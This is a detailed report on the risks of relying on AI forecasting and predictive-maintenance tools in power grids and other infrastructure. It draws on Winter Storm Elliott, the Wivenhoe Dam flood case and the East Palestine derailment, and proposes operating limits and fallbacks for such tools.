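Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The National Weather Service had warned of severe cold as early as 14 December. At the worst point, unexpected failures had taken 90,500 MW of generation out of service. Grid companies in the south-east disconnected more than 5,400 MW of demand at various times, the largest deliberate disconnection recorded in the eastern grid.

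FERC and NERC examined 64 forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, made by eight grid companies one to four days ahead. Only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25% for the 23rd and 8.51% for the 24th. These averages overstate the error in the last forecast before each peak, because forecasts generally improved as the day approached, but the later forecasts could still be poor. PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th, made about 26 hours earlier, was 8.62% too low, according to slides by the consultant Sotkiewicz. A PJM spokesperson told S&P Global that the error for the peak on the 23rd was 8%, but it was about 10% based on the figures in the same article, a forecast of 127,000 MW and an actual peak of 140,500 MW.

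Several of the weaknesses described above contributed to these misses. Most of the companies trained their models on three years of data, which contained few holiday weekends and little or no cold this severe. Companies expected the holiday to lower demand, as it usually does, but in the cold it did not. PJM took weather data from three vendors, but told S&P Global that its model "had never seen the conditions". Some companies later reran their models with the actual temperatures and still got the wrong demand, so better weather forecasts alone would not have fixed the problem.

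It is harder to establish how much of this was a failure of AI, because FERC and NERC did not classify the eight companies' forecasts by type of model. They describe one method in detail, a set of 24 regression models, one for each hour of the day, that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) used in its assessment for the whole winter. A regression fits a formula to past data, and ERCOT counts the simplest kind, linear regression, as machine learning. By that broad definition, machine learning was certainly in use. PJM said an "algorithm" produced its forecast, which could mean a regression or a neural network. The storm is therefore good evidence about models that learn from past demand, but weak evidence about neural networks in particular.

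In Texas, the problem was instead that the backup forecasting system was weaker than the main one. On 6 December, ERCOT had upgraded its main system, made by Itron, and the new version subtracted the effect of holidays twice. Staff noticed the anomaly in the days before the storm, as good operators should, and according to Itron, ERCOT then relied on other forecasts. The backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster later said that its errors were larger than Itron's models would have produced. The forecast peak for 22 December was 67,775 MW, but demand reached 73,658 MW.

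Whether customers lost power depended more on how much generation failed, and whether neighbouring systems had any to spare, than on forecast errors. LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error, and had the lowest average errors for 24 December. Both still had to disconnect customers during the storm. PJM disconnected nobody, although its forecasts were much too low. TVA lost nearly 6,000 MW in about seven hours on 23 December, or almost 20% of its peak demand. Equipment froze or broke down, and gas supplies failed. Several companies had counted on imports in an emergency, but what caused their own shortages also left their neighbours short at the same time.

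PJM lost far more generation to unexpected failures than it misjudged in its forecast. It expected to have about 158,000 MW of generation available on 23 December, 31,000 MW more than forecast demand. That margin would have covered even the larger estimate of its forecast error, 13,500 MW. But by the next morning, unexpected failures had put more than 46,000 MW of generation out of service. FERC's announcement of the findings accordingly concentrated on standards for cold weather and the reliability of gas supplies.

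The estimate of available generation was itself a kind of forecast, and PJM relied on it too heavily. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) explains that owners must update the figures for how quickly each power station can start. For 23 December, owners reported that they would need more notice for only 37 of 578 gas-fired units, and PJM's operators treated the others as available on their normal terms. PJM had little or no warning of 92% of the unit failures. It could not have known which units would fail, but it had reason to expect that many would, because 22% of its generation had failed in the cold spell of January 2014, close to the 24% that failed during Elliott.

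The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from Oklahoma to North Dakota, handled forecast uncertainty differently. A dedicated team groups past errors in forecasts of demand, wind and power station failures by the weather in which they occurred, then applies them to each hour of the coming week to give operators a middling case and two more severe ones. Before and during the storm, SPP used these results to order power stations to prepare days in advance, including several gigawatts of mostly gas-fired generation that needed time to secure fuel. Its forecasts of peak demand were wrong by 9%, about as bad as PJM's, but it did not have to disconnect customers. SPP also had strong winds on 22 December and was further from the worst of the generation failures, so its method only partly explains this outcome.

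### AI weather models on record extremes

During Winter Storm Elliott, the companies mostly lacked past demand data for such cold. A utility that switches to an AI weather model may add the same weakness to the weather forecasts it uses to predict demand. Physics-based models calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture using equations that still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, whereas AI models learn from several decades of past weather. Many AI models are also trained to minimise their average error, which rewards forecasts near the middle of the range of possible outcomes.

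*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with AI models including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models do well on standard tests, but on record heat, cold and wind their errors were larger than the physics-based model's at nearly every forecast range. They predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. These errors grew larger the further the weather went beyond the old record. Both temperature errors lead a grid company to underestimate demand for cooling or heating.

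Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, then used it to forecast category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model may therefore still forecast record-breaking weather in one region if comparable weather has occurred in another, but the risk of failure is greater when the weather is new everywhere.

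Some evidence favors AI models. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2025) examines three disasters. In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, which broke records by a wide margin, AI models matched ECMWF's physics-based model at some locations but did worse across the whole region and period. They forecast the North American winter storm of the same year substantially better than the physics-based model did. Three events are too few to establish a general pattern, but grid companies most need to predict events like the winter storm.

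These tests mostly used models first released in 2022 or 2023, and newer systems may do better, particularly those that produce many versions of a forecast. A utility should ask its supplier for the forecast's errors on record-breaking days at the utility's own locations, as well as the usual average error. The supplier will have few such days to test on, so the utility should treat even a good result with some caution.

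### Wivenhoe and the cost of ignoring a forecast

Operators can also pay too little attention to forecasts. In January 2011, days of heavy rain filled Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia. The dam stores drinking water and holds back floods, so its engineers have to decide how much water to release and when. They based their releases mainly on rain that had already fallen. As the lake approached dangerous levels, they had to release far more water, and the river flooded thousands of properties. No AI was involved, and the forecasts came from the national weather bureau.

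More than 6,000 people and businesses joined a lawsuit arguing that the bureau had forecast heavy rain and that the engineers should have released more water earlier to make room for it. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales agreed and found the dam's owner, Seqwater, liable along with Sunwater, another state-owned water company, and the state of Queensland. Sunwater and the state later settled for A$440 million. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment against it.

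Acting on an uncertain forecast can be worthwhile even if the forecast is usually wrong. Suppose releasing water early costs $10 million in closed bridges and lost drinking water, and saves $500 million in flood damage if extreme rain follows. The release is worthwhile whenever the chance of that rain exceeds 2%, but an engineer who waits for rain to reach the ground acts as if the chance were zero.

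The engineers also had reasons to be cautious. A forecast that is accurate for the region can still be wrong about which valley gets the rain, and large tributaries join the river below Wivenhoe. If the rain falls over those tributaries instead of above the dam, water released early adds to the flood it was supposed to prevent.

The appeal decided whether Seqwater was legally at fault, not whether heavier use of forecasts would have reduced the flood, and an engineer's reasonable choice can still turn out badly. The dam's operating manual required the engineers to use the best available rainfall forecasts when predicting the lake's level, but the two sides spent years disputing how much weight the manual gave those forecasts. A rule setting out in advance how far engineers could use a forecast would have narrowed that dispute.

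## How reliance on predictive maintenance fails

Errors in predictive maintenance can go unnoticed for much longer than errors in forecasts. A utility may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. If a crew replaces a transformer because a model flagged it, the utility may never learn whether the transformer would have failed.

Predictive maintenance tools are attractive because planned work is quicker than emergency work. Oncor, the largest utility in Texas, has more than a million small transformers that supply streets and individual buildings. According to *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022), replacing one after it fails can take more than four hours, while a planned replacement often takes less than one. A transformer with a damaged coil also tends to keep working for a while at an abnormal voltage, so a utility that monitors the voltage has time to act.

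### From readings to a work order

A transformer contains two coils of insulated wire, and the ratio between their numbers of turns sets the output voltage. If insulation in the input coil breaks down, some turns drop out of use and the output voltage rises. Ashok, Li and colleagues, in *Online Detection of Inter-turn Winding Faults in Single-Phase Distribution Transformers*, look for this rise in smart-meter data with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time. In a simple version, the anomaly score after reading *t* is

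*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d*ₜ − *k*)

where *d* is how far the voltage is above that of neighbouring transformers and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. With an allowance of 1 volt, a transformer that stays 1.5 volts high adds 0.5 to its score at each reading and reaches a threshold of 10 after 20 readings. A single spike of 5 volts adds only 4, and normal readings soon bring the score back to zero.

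For large transformers, engineers also measure the gases that form as the insulating oil decomposes, such as hydrogen and carbon monoxide. *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025) describes how experts score these gases as part of an overall rating of the transformer's condition.

Neither kind of score is a probability of failure. To estimate one, engineers train a model on past readings labelled by whether a failure followed within a set period. In *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026) combine a window of recent readings with facts such as the equipment's age and the time since its last maintenance. A neural network condenses these inputs into a short summary, which the model uses to calculate the probability of at least one failure in the period ahead. They point out that a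 very short period can make the predictions unstable, while a very long one makes them hard to act on. They tested the method only on 27 simulated refrigerators, so the paper illustrates the technique but provides little evidence of its accuracy on a grid.

A remaining-life estimate starts from how long similar equipment has lasted. If 60% of transformers of one type survive to 45 years and 54% survive to 50, a 45-year-old one has a 10% chance of failing in the next five years (1 − 54/60). These survival rates are hard to estimate because few transformers have failed. *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (2009) used 710 records, only 62 of them failures. For a transformer still in service, the records show only that its life exceeds its present age. Records that begin after some units have failed also omit those units, which makes old transformers look more durable than they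 are unless engineers correct for it. The study's prediction ranges account only for the small sample and the chance involved in future failures, and assume that the underlying model is right.

The utility then sets a threshold above which the software creates a work order. If a visit costs $500 and would prevent a $10,000 loss, it saves money on average whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%. In practice, the number of crews may determine the threshold, and the utility visits the highest-scoring units until the crews run out of time. In a test on naval machinery, *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) varied the alarm threshold from 1.5 to 10.5 and found a good balance only between 7.5 and 9. Badly chosen settings produced too many false alarms or predicted no failure at all.

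### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers and 50 will fail this year. T&D World's *Predicting Distribution Transformer Failures* (2018) reports a similar rate at ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, where about 2,000 transformers fail each year, less than 0.5% of the total. Suppose also that the utility's model flags 80% of the transformers that will fail (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity).

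The model flags 40 of the 50 failing units and misses ten. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 healthy ones, or about 498. Only 40 of its roughly 538 alarms, or about 7%, are real. Most are false because the base rate, the share of all units that will fail, is low. Healthy transformers so outnumber failing ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the failing ones can. The table adds two other invented settings of the same model.

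| Threshold | Failures flagged (of 50) | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 3 | 1,990 | 2% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 498 | 7% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% |

The tool can be worth using even when few of its alarms are real. If each visit costs $500 and each failure costs $10,000, the middle setting costs $269,000 in visits and prevents $400,000 in losses. Overall accuracy is a much worse guide to the tool's value. The model classifies 95% of the transformers correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly.

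Published test results often come from data in which failures are far more common than in operation. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports results on a standard set of aircraft engine data in which 25 of 100 engines needed maintenance. The model caught 24 of the 25 and raised three false alarms among the other 75, so eight in nine alarms were real. With the same error rates on the 10,000 transformers, it would catch 48 of 50 failures but raise about 398 false alarms, and only 11% of its alarms would be real. A utility that expected eight in nine alarms to be real would hire too few crews and might wrongly conclude that the model had broken.

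### What inspection still catches

Now suppose the utility already has routine inspections that catch 60% of failing transformers, and that crews repair every fault that either method finds. Inspection alone misses 20 of the 50 failures, and the model alone misses ten. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, inspection would catch 60% of the ten that the model misses, so together they would miss only four. Stopping inspection would then raise the number of missed failures from four to ten. A manager who compares only the separate results overlooks this increase, because replacing inspection with the model appears to halve the number of missed failures.

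Independence is a strong assumption. Inspectors and models may both rely on heat to find faults, and both miss a fault that produces none. The number of faults missed by both depends on the share of the model's misses that inspection catches, which can be very different from the 60% it catches overall. In every row below, inspection on its own still catches 30 of the 50 faults.

| Share of the model's ten misses that inspection catches | Missed by both | Extra failures missed if inspection stops |
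|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 60% (independent) | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |

This share is hard to measure in advance. The model leaves 9,462 transformers unflagged, and ten of them will fail, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one that will fail. A quicker method is to check what the last inspection reported for each failure that the model missed in past years. Once the utility stops inspecting, it also loses this evidence. The share may fall even while inspections continue, if inspectors become complacent about transformers that the model rates as healthy.

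Keeping every inspection can waste money. If each inspection costs $200, covering the unflagged transformers costs about $1.9 million a year and catches six more failures, or about $315,000 per failure. That is too much for a small transformer on a pole, but worth paying for a large one whose failure could black out a district. The lack of a flag is useful evidence, since it lowers the estimated chance of failure from one in 200 to about one in 950. A utility can reasonably use it to inspect cheap equipment less often, provided it keeps enough inspections to notice when the model gets worse.

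### Faults missing from the training data

Equipment that rarely fails provides little failure data for training a model. *Use of survival analysis and simulation to improve maintenance planning* (2023) reports that TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has recorded few major failures since 1989 in its instrument transformers, the devices that scale down high voltages and currents so that meters can measure them. Recorded failures have risen significantly in recent years, so a model trained mainly on the earlier decades would probably underestimate the current danger. On the railways, *TPA-AD* (2026) tested a bearing-fault detection method on a single retained record of a real failure in a high-speed train, from a case in which temperature monitoring had failed. Success on one record is very weak evidence that the method would detect other kinds of bearing fault.

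Developers often make up for a shortage of fault records by creating artificial ones. *Benchmarking Traditional Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Fault Detection* (2025) used a common technique that blends existing fault records into new ones, and lists the noise this may introduce among its limitations. Blending adds examples of known kinds of fault, but it cannot create examples of a kind that nobody has recorded.

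Training data can also lack conditions the equipment will face later. ComEd trained a model on 90 days of half-hourly voltage readings to predict which transformers would fail in the following six weeks. The engineers randomly set aside 20% of the transformers for testing. The best version scored 0.84 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1, and it could identify almost 60% of the failing units with hardly any false alarms. It performed well within each of three separate periods, but poorly when the engineers trained it on one period and applied it to another.

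T&D World attributes this to the way the engineers arranged the data. Each column held the readings from one moment, such as 2 p.m. on a hot summer Saturday, when all the transformers were under similar load. The model had no load data. The time of the reading served as a substitute, but it was useless in another season. Splitting the data randomly could not expose the problem because the training and test groups covered the same 90 days. A buyer should therefore ask how the model performed on a later period than the one it was trained on. ComEd also did not try to predict the many failures caused by weather or wildlife, so other defences would be needed against those even if a model of this type were perfect.

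After deployment, the clearest sign of this problem is a run of failures that occurred without an alarm and share a cause, manufacturer or location.

### Repairs and inspections that distort the record

When a utility acts on a model's correct warnings, it prevents the failures that would have confirmed them, and so loses some of the data needed to judge the model. Suppose the utility replaces all 538 flagged transformers. By the end of the year, none of the flagged units has failed and ten unflagged ones have. A literal reading of the records is that the model caught nothing and raised 538 false alarms, while the model's vendor could claim 538 prevented failures. The replacements actually prevented 40 failures, but no one could determine that from the records.

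Replacing transformers that the model flags can also make the model less accurate when engineers retrain it. If they label the replaced transformers as units that did not fail, the retrained model will treat an abnormal voltage as harmless. They can avoid this by recording that each unit was removed early and that its outcome is unknown. But if crews replace every unit with a high score, engineers cannot observe whether such units would have failed.

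The utility can recover part of the missing evidence by taking apart the transformers that crews remove, because a burnt coil indicates that the alarm was probably right. It could also leave a random sample of flagged units in service and watch them closely, which is reasonable for a small transformer that serves a few houses and has a spare nearby but would be reckless for a bearing on a train carrying chemicals.

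Inspection distorts the records in a different way, because crews find faults only where they look. Suppose a water company has 1,000 sections of iron pipe and 1,000 of plastic, and 2% of each have a hidden leak. Its model rates iron as riskier, so crews inspect 500 iron sections and 50 plastic ones. They find ten leaks in the iron and one in the plastic. A model that learns from the number of leaks found will rate iron as ten times as risky as plastic and send even more crews there. If the leak rate in plastic then doubles, 50 inspections will find only two leaks, and plastic will still look safer.

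The company can spot this by dividing the number of leaks found by the number of inspections for each material, which gives 2% for both in the first year. That correction works only if crews choose sections of each material at random. If they inspect only the sections the model ranks highest, the company learns nothing about the rest. A few random inspections each year would provide an independent check, although 50 are too few to measure a 2% rate with any confidence.

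### Broken sensors and ignored alarms

A broken sensor can make failing equipment look healthy. If a temperature sensor sticks at 60°C, its readings stay within the normal range while the equipment overheats. Software may also fill a gap in the data with a zero, which the model treats as a measurement. Benamirouche and colleagues give the model a second value for every sensor, which is 1 if the reading is valid and 0 if it is missing, to distinguish a real zero from a missing reading. The second value helps only if something has identified the reading as invalid, and a stuck sensor that keeps sending plausible numbers may pass as valid.

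Working meters can also give misleading readings. ComEd often found that readings from two meters under the same transformer differed by more than 10 volts at the same moment, although a change of 5 volts can indicate a coming failure. Its engineers had to select the most representative readings before they could train any model.

Detecting broken sensors involves the same trade-off as detecting broken transformers. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) examined ways to find faulty rain gauges in weather-station networks in Kenya and Oklahoma. Its targets were to miss no more than 5% of faults and to keep the false-alarm rate below 20%, because sending a technician to a working station wastes scarce resources. These targets allowed for slower detection, within the 90 days that the Kenyan network's existing satellite check takes. A blocked gauge can therefore report dry weather for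 weeks before anybody visits. Maintenance planners can look for sensors whose readings never vary, and for alarms that decrease when fewer sensors are reporting.

False alarms may also lead crews to stop responding. In the transformer example, a crew finds a real fault about once in every 13 visits. If tired or sceptical crews start skipping half the alarms, the utility catches 20 failures instead of 40 and misses 30, compared with the 20 it missed with inspection alone. The model catches more failures than inspection alone only while crews follow up more than three-quarters of the real alarms. Skipping a correct alarm is under-reliance, and it compounds the over-reliance of a utility that has stopped inspections because it trusts the model.

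*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that AI alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that dependence on AI can lead to omission errors. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A planner can watch for alarm fatigue by tracking how long crews take to visit after an alarm and how many alarms they close without a visit.

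### The hot bearing at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Eleven of them were tank cars carrying hazardous material. The train had passed three trackside detectors that measure bearing temperature. These detectors applied fixed thresholds and used no AI, but the case shows how a warning system can register a fault and still fail.

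The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. The railway's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above the outside air temperature, and treated anything over 200°F as critical. The detectors recorded the following temperatures for the failing bearing:

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above outside air | Response |
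|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | None |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | Low-priority alert to railway staff, not to the crew |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew |

The crew was already slowing the train when it derailed. The NTSB found that the Salem alert did not reflect the bearing's true condition, and that design constraints make such detectors likely to give misleadingly low temperatures. This inaccuracy, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors left the crew without enough warning to stop. Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration's investigation also found that the bearing had overheated, and pointed to the railway's procedures and "inadequate staffing" for passing on detector information.

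The crew did not over-rely on the detectors in the sense used here, because it received no warning early enough to act on. But the company did have evidence. The bearing's temperature rose by 65°F in the roughly 11 miles between Sebring and Salem, or about 6°F a mile. At that rate it would pass the 170°F limit about 11 miles beyond Salem, well before the next detector. This calculation is easy with hindsight. A rule that stopped trains whenever a bearing's temperature rose would also stop many with sound bearings, for the same reason that most transformer alarms are false. But a low-priority alert takes little effort to investigate if enough staff are on duty.

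An AI model might have recognised the trend sooner, but it would still have depended on the same low readings and on someone to receive its warning and call the train.

### What field evaluations report

To judge a tool in service, a utility needs to know what share of failures the tool misses and how many false alarms it raises. Evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 seldom give both figures from live operation, and those that come closest are mostly from outside infrastructure.

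*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes one of the largest live trials, in which a system spent a month predicting failures among more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI software, in a data centre. Each alert set off costly work, such as moving jobs to other machines, so the developers chose a threshold that kept false alarms low. They report what share of the alerts were right but not what share of the failures the system caught, because the total number of failures is confidential. A system can do very well on the first measure and still miss many failures. In the transformer example, raising the threshold from middle to high makes an alarm five times as likely to be real but doubles the number of missed failures.

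*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a prototype that uses a language model to raise alarms about industrial equipment. In 20 tests with mostly healthy signals, the prototype raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. The paper describes this 5% false-alarm rate as much better than that of existing systems, but notes that false alarms would increase if the prototype ran longer on healthy equipment. At 5% per test, a company that tested 1,000 healthy machines daily would receive about 50 false alarms a day.

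Railway tools of this kind are less mature. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostic Framework for Passive Ultrasonic Detection of Railway Wheel Defects* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.66, meaning the model correctly identified 66% of the examples in each category, on average. The researchers have not yet built the handheld version they want for collecting field data.

Evidence from power companies is encouraging but includes few figures. EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, combined AI models with its older rule-based software for assessing transformers. EPRI's *Transmission Asset Management Analytics* reports that on a large US utility's fleet, the combination predicted failures better and raised fewer false alarms than either the AI or the rules alone, but the summary gives no rates. Duke Energy also combines engineering rules with machine learning, and T&D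 World's *Duke Energy's Hybrid Approach to AI* calls the result "excellent but imperfect" and more accurate than either method alone. These findings are a reason to keep engineering rules when adding a model, but another utility cannot use them to estimate how many failures the combined system would miss.

Claims about savings need more caution. In the title of *Grid Asset Intelligence*, the software vendor LLumin promises to cut energy loss by 15%, but in the text it claims instead that utilities without predictive maintenance "may lose up to 15%" of the energy they transmit because of transformer problems. The US Energy Information Administration puts US transmission and distribution losses from all causes at only about 5%. CISA's figures of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs are targets in a fictional example about a generator. In that example, CISA names premature replacement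 as the risk of a wrong prediction but omits the more dangerous possibility that the tool reports a failing generator as healthy.

Independent testing would help. T&D World's *Industry Challenge* describes EPRI's plan to collect oil and gas measurements from working and failed transformers, give developers some of the data for training, and keep some to test their tools against traditional methods. If failed transformers make up a larger share of the test data than of a real fleet, a utility will have to recalculate the expected false alarms using its own failure rate before deciding how many crews it needs.

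## Setting limits on use before deployment

Before a utility puts a tool into service, it can specify which decisions the tool may influence, under what conditions, and what staff will do without it. These questions are much harder to settle during a storm, or in court afterwards, as in the Wivenhoe Dam case.

Setting limits takes five steps: list the tools and decisions, sort the decisions, specify what each tool may do, set its operating range, and staff a fallback. These steps rest more on engineering judgement than on controlled trials. Two contrasting decisions illustrate them. One is postponing a transformer inspection because a model rates the transformer as healthy. The other is load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers during a shortage to keep the rest of the grid running.

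### List decisions as well as tools

Purchasing records provide a quick list of tools, but they omit spreadsheets that forecasters built and AI features that suppliers added in updates, and they don't show who acts on the output. Building the list from decisions takes longer, because someone has to ask each shift and planning team what they look at before they act, but it finds the tools people actually use. A utility can begin with the purchasing records and interview teams only about decisions that could cut off service to many customers. For each decision, the list should name the tool and its version, its data sources, the person who acts, and what that person would use if the tool were unavailable.

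One tool's output may also be another's input. A weather forecast is used to forecast demand, which determines the reserve, which determines whether an operator has to shed load. One wrong temperature can affect every step, and a list of separate tools wouldn't show this. The problem with a poor list usually becomes clear when a supplier changes a model and nobody can say which decisions the change affects.

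### Sort decisions by what a mistake would do

Limits on a tool's use should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff can undo it, and how long they have to check. If a utility wrongly postpones the inspection of a small transformer, a street may lose power for a few hours. Planners have weeks to reconsider and can send a crew at any time before the transformer fails. In load shedding, disconnecting too few customers can bring down the whole grid, while disconnecting too many cuts people off needlessly. The operator may have only minutes to choose, and restoring power an hour later does not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped.

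A utility that scores each answer from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe) can classify the decision by its worst score, because an average can make a severe risk look moderate. Postponing the inspection of a large transformer that supplies a whole district, for example, might score 3 for harm and 1 for each of the other two answers, which averages only 1.7. Using the worst score puts more decisions in the top class, though, and if most end up there, staff will check them all superficially. If serious near misses keep coming from the bottom class, the utility has sorted too leniently.

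### Fix what the tool may do

The utility can let a tool inform the operator, recommend an action, or act unless the operator stops it. If the tool only informs, the operator has to work out what to do, which takes time but keeps them in practice. A recommendation saves that time but gives the operator less practice at choosing. A tool that acts unless stopped is the fastest, but it goes ahead whenever the operator doesn't respond, even if they never saw the plan.

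Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person has time to check. Suppose a shortage leaves 10 minutes to shed 1,500 MW of load, but an operator needs 20 minutes to check that a recommended list of circuits spares the hospitals. The operator must then either accept the list unchecked or ignore it. The tool should instead draft several lists hours before an expected shortage, so that the operator can check them in advance and choose one when it's needed. For shortages that develop within seconds, grids already have automatic relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far.

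For small transformers, it is reasonable to let the tool postpone inspections unless a planner stops it, since the planner has weeks to object. Few planners will object, though, because nothing prompts them to review the tool's decisions. The utility should therefore limit how long the tool can postpone an inspection and keep inspecting a random sample of these transformers.

A bad choice of limits can be visible in the logs. For example, operators may be approving recommendations within seconds, or planners may be copying a tool's estimates straight into work orders when the tool was meant only to inform them.

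### The bright line proposed by equipment suppliers

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) takes another approach, proposing "bright-line criteria" that set different limits for different types of AI. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops standards for industrial control, published the briefing but does not present it as its official position. The briefing grew out of research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at NERC, with a working group made up largely of companies that sell control equipment, such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric.

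The briefing's main rule is that generative AI, such as a language model, must not act on its own in the most critical systems. A person, called the "command broker", must make the final decision. Classical machine learning may act on its own even in these systems. The briefing bases this distinction on determinism. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it, whereas a language model's output may vary.

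| Criticality of the system | Generative AI | Classical machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as reactor safety or systems whose failure could black out a region | Guides the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
| Middle | Suggests actions to the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
| Lowest | May take limited actions on its own | May act on its own |

Some of this is easy to test. The criteria use categories that nuclear and grid regulators already apply, and an auditor can trace whether any command can reach a switch from a language model without a person sending it. It is harder to test whether the command broker really decides, because the criteria set no minimum decision time and no share of errors that the person must catch. An operator who approves everything in two seconds would satisfy them. The criteria also require "extensive testing" and red-teaming,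 in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, but set no pass mark for either.

The briefing also draws the line in a confusing place. It separates the highest class from the middle one, but both require a human decision when generative AI is used, so the rule for generative AI changes only in the lowest class.

A more serious problem is that determinism is little evidence of accuracy, since a deterministic tool can repeat the same mistake every time. In one of the briefing's invented cases, an operator sets the limit for an electric-vehicle charging station using a day-ahead forecast from a support vector machine, a classical method. The forecast is wrong, the chargers overload the local line, and the area loses power. The briefing rates this event as highest criticality, yet its criteria would allow the same model to set the limit without an operator. It suggests checking such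 decisions against live grid data, which would help with either type of AI.

The bright line is still useful as a ban on language models operating switches, because an auditor can enforce it. For other tools, the briefing describes an older method, in which engineers enclosed the complex software of some very high-impact systems in a simple protective device. They could not prove how the software would behave in every case, but they could test the device completely. In load shedding, such a device could block any command to disconnect a hospital's circuit, whether it came from a tool or a person.

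### State the operating range in numbers

A utility can set numerical limits on when a tool may be used, so that a tired operator does not have to decide whether conditions are "normal." For example, it can approve a demand forecast only for temperatures between −10°C and 38°C, with readings less than five minutes old and no more than 2% of meters missing. It should base the temperature limits on the days on which it tested the tool. Such limits can rule out a forecast before any harm occurs. Companies had more than a week's warning of severe cold before Winter Storm Elliott, which was enough time to treat their usual forecasts as out of range.

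The utility also needs a rule for withdrawing a model based on its errors, because it cannot list every condition that might make a model unreliable. Suppose a forecasting model's error exceeds 3% on one day in 20 even when it is working normally. Withdrawing the model after a single such error would take it out of service about 18 times a year. Waiting for two in a row would reduce this to about once a year if the errors are independent, but would usually be too slow for a short storm, so the utility still needs the rule based on known conditions.

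The same trade-off applies to maintenance. The transformer model in the earlier example leaves an average of about ten failing units unflagged each year, with some variation by chance. If the utility withdraws the model when unflagged failures reach 17 in a year, it has about a 3% chance of withdrawing a model that still works as expected and a 78% chance of withdrawing one whose misses have doubled. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises these chances to about 14% and 93%. A year is a long time to wait, so a cluster of similar unflagged failures should also trigger a review.

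Withdrawal can mean switching the tool off or restricting what it may do, for example by letting it display information but not recommend actions. Restricting it keeps useful information available, but a wrong number on the screen can still sway the operator. The range of conditions in which the tool may be used is probably too wide if it excludes nothing during record weather, and probably too narrow if staff override it every week.

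### Staff the fallback

The fallback can be older software, a manual procedure or a cautious default, such as returning to inspections at fixed intervals. Older software is quick to start but may share the main tool's data and errors. A manual procedure is more independent but needs people who still practise it. A cautious default needs little judgement but can require a lot of labour. If one crew can inspect 1,700 transformers a year, six crews can cover 10,000 in that time. A utility that kept only two crews after installing its model would need almost three years, so it would not have a workable fallback.

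Staff may also have to replace several tools at once, because one storm can create conditions outside the range of all of them. If a single forecaster is the fallback for demand, wind and river inflow, and each forecast takes an hour, the last one will be ready after three hours. The utility can measure this delay with an unannounced drill at night, timed from when the tools are withdrawn to the first usable decision. If the drill takes longer than the decision allows, the utility needs more staff or must give the tools a smaller role.

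The table applies the steps to both decisions, with invented limits:

| Step | Postponing inspection of a small transformer | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Weeks | Minutes |
| What the tool may do | Postpone for up to a year unless a planner objects | Recommend lists that operators checked earlier that day |
| Operating range | Transformer types in the test data, with valid voltage readings | Circuit loads less than five minutes old and a hospital list updated this month |
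| What takes it out of use | 17 unflagged failures in a year | Data outside the range, or a list that sheds less than 90% of the expected load |
| Fallback | Inspection at fixed intervals, with enough crews | A printed list that one operator can start using within five minutes |

### Lake Mendocino

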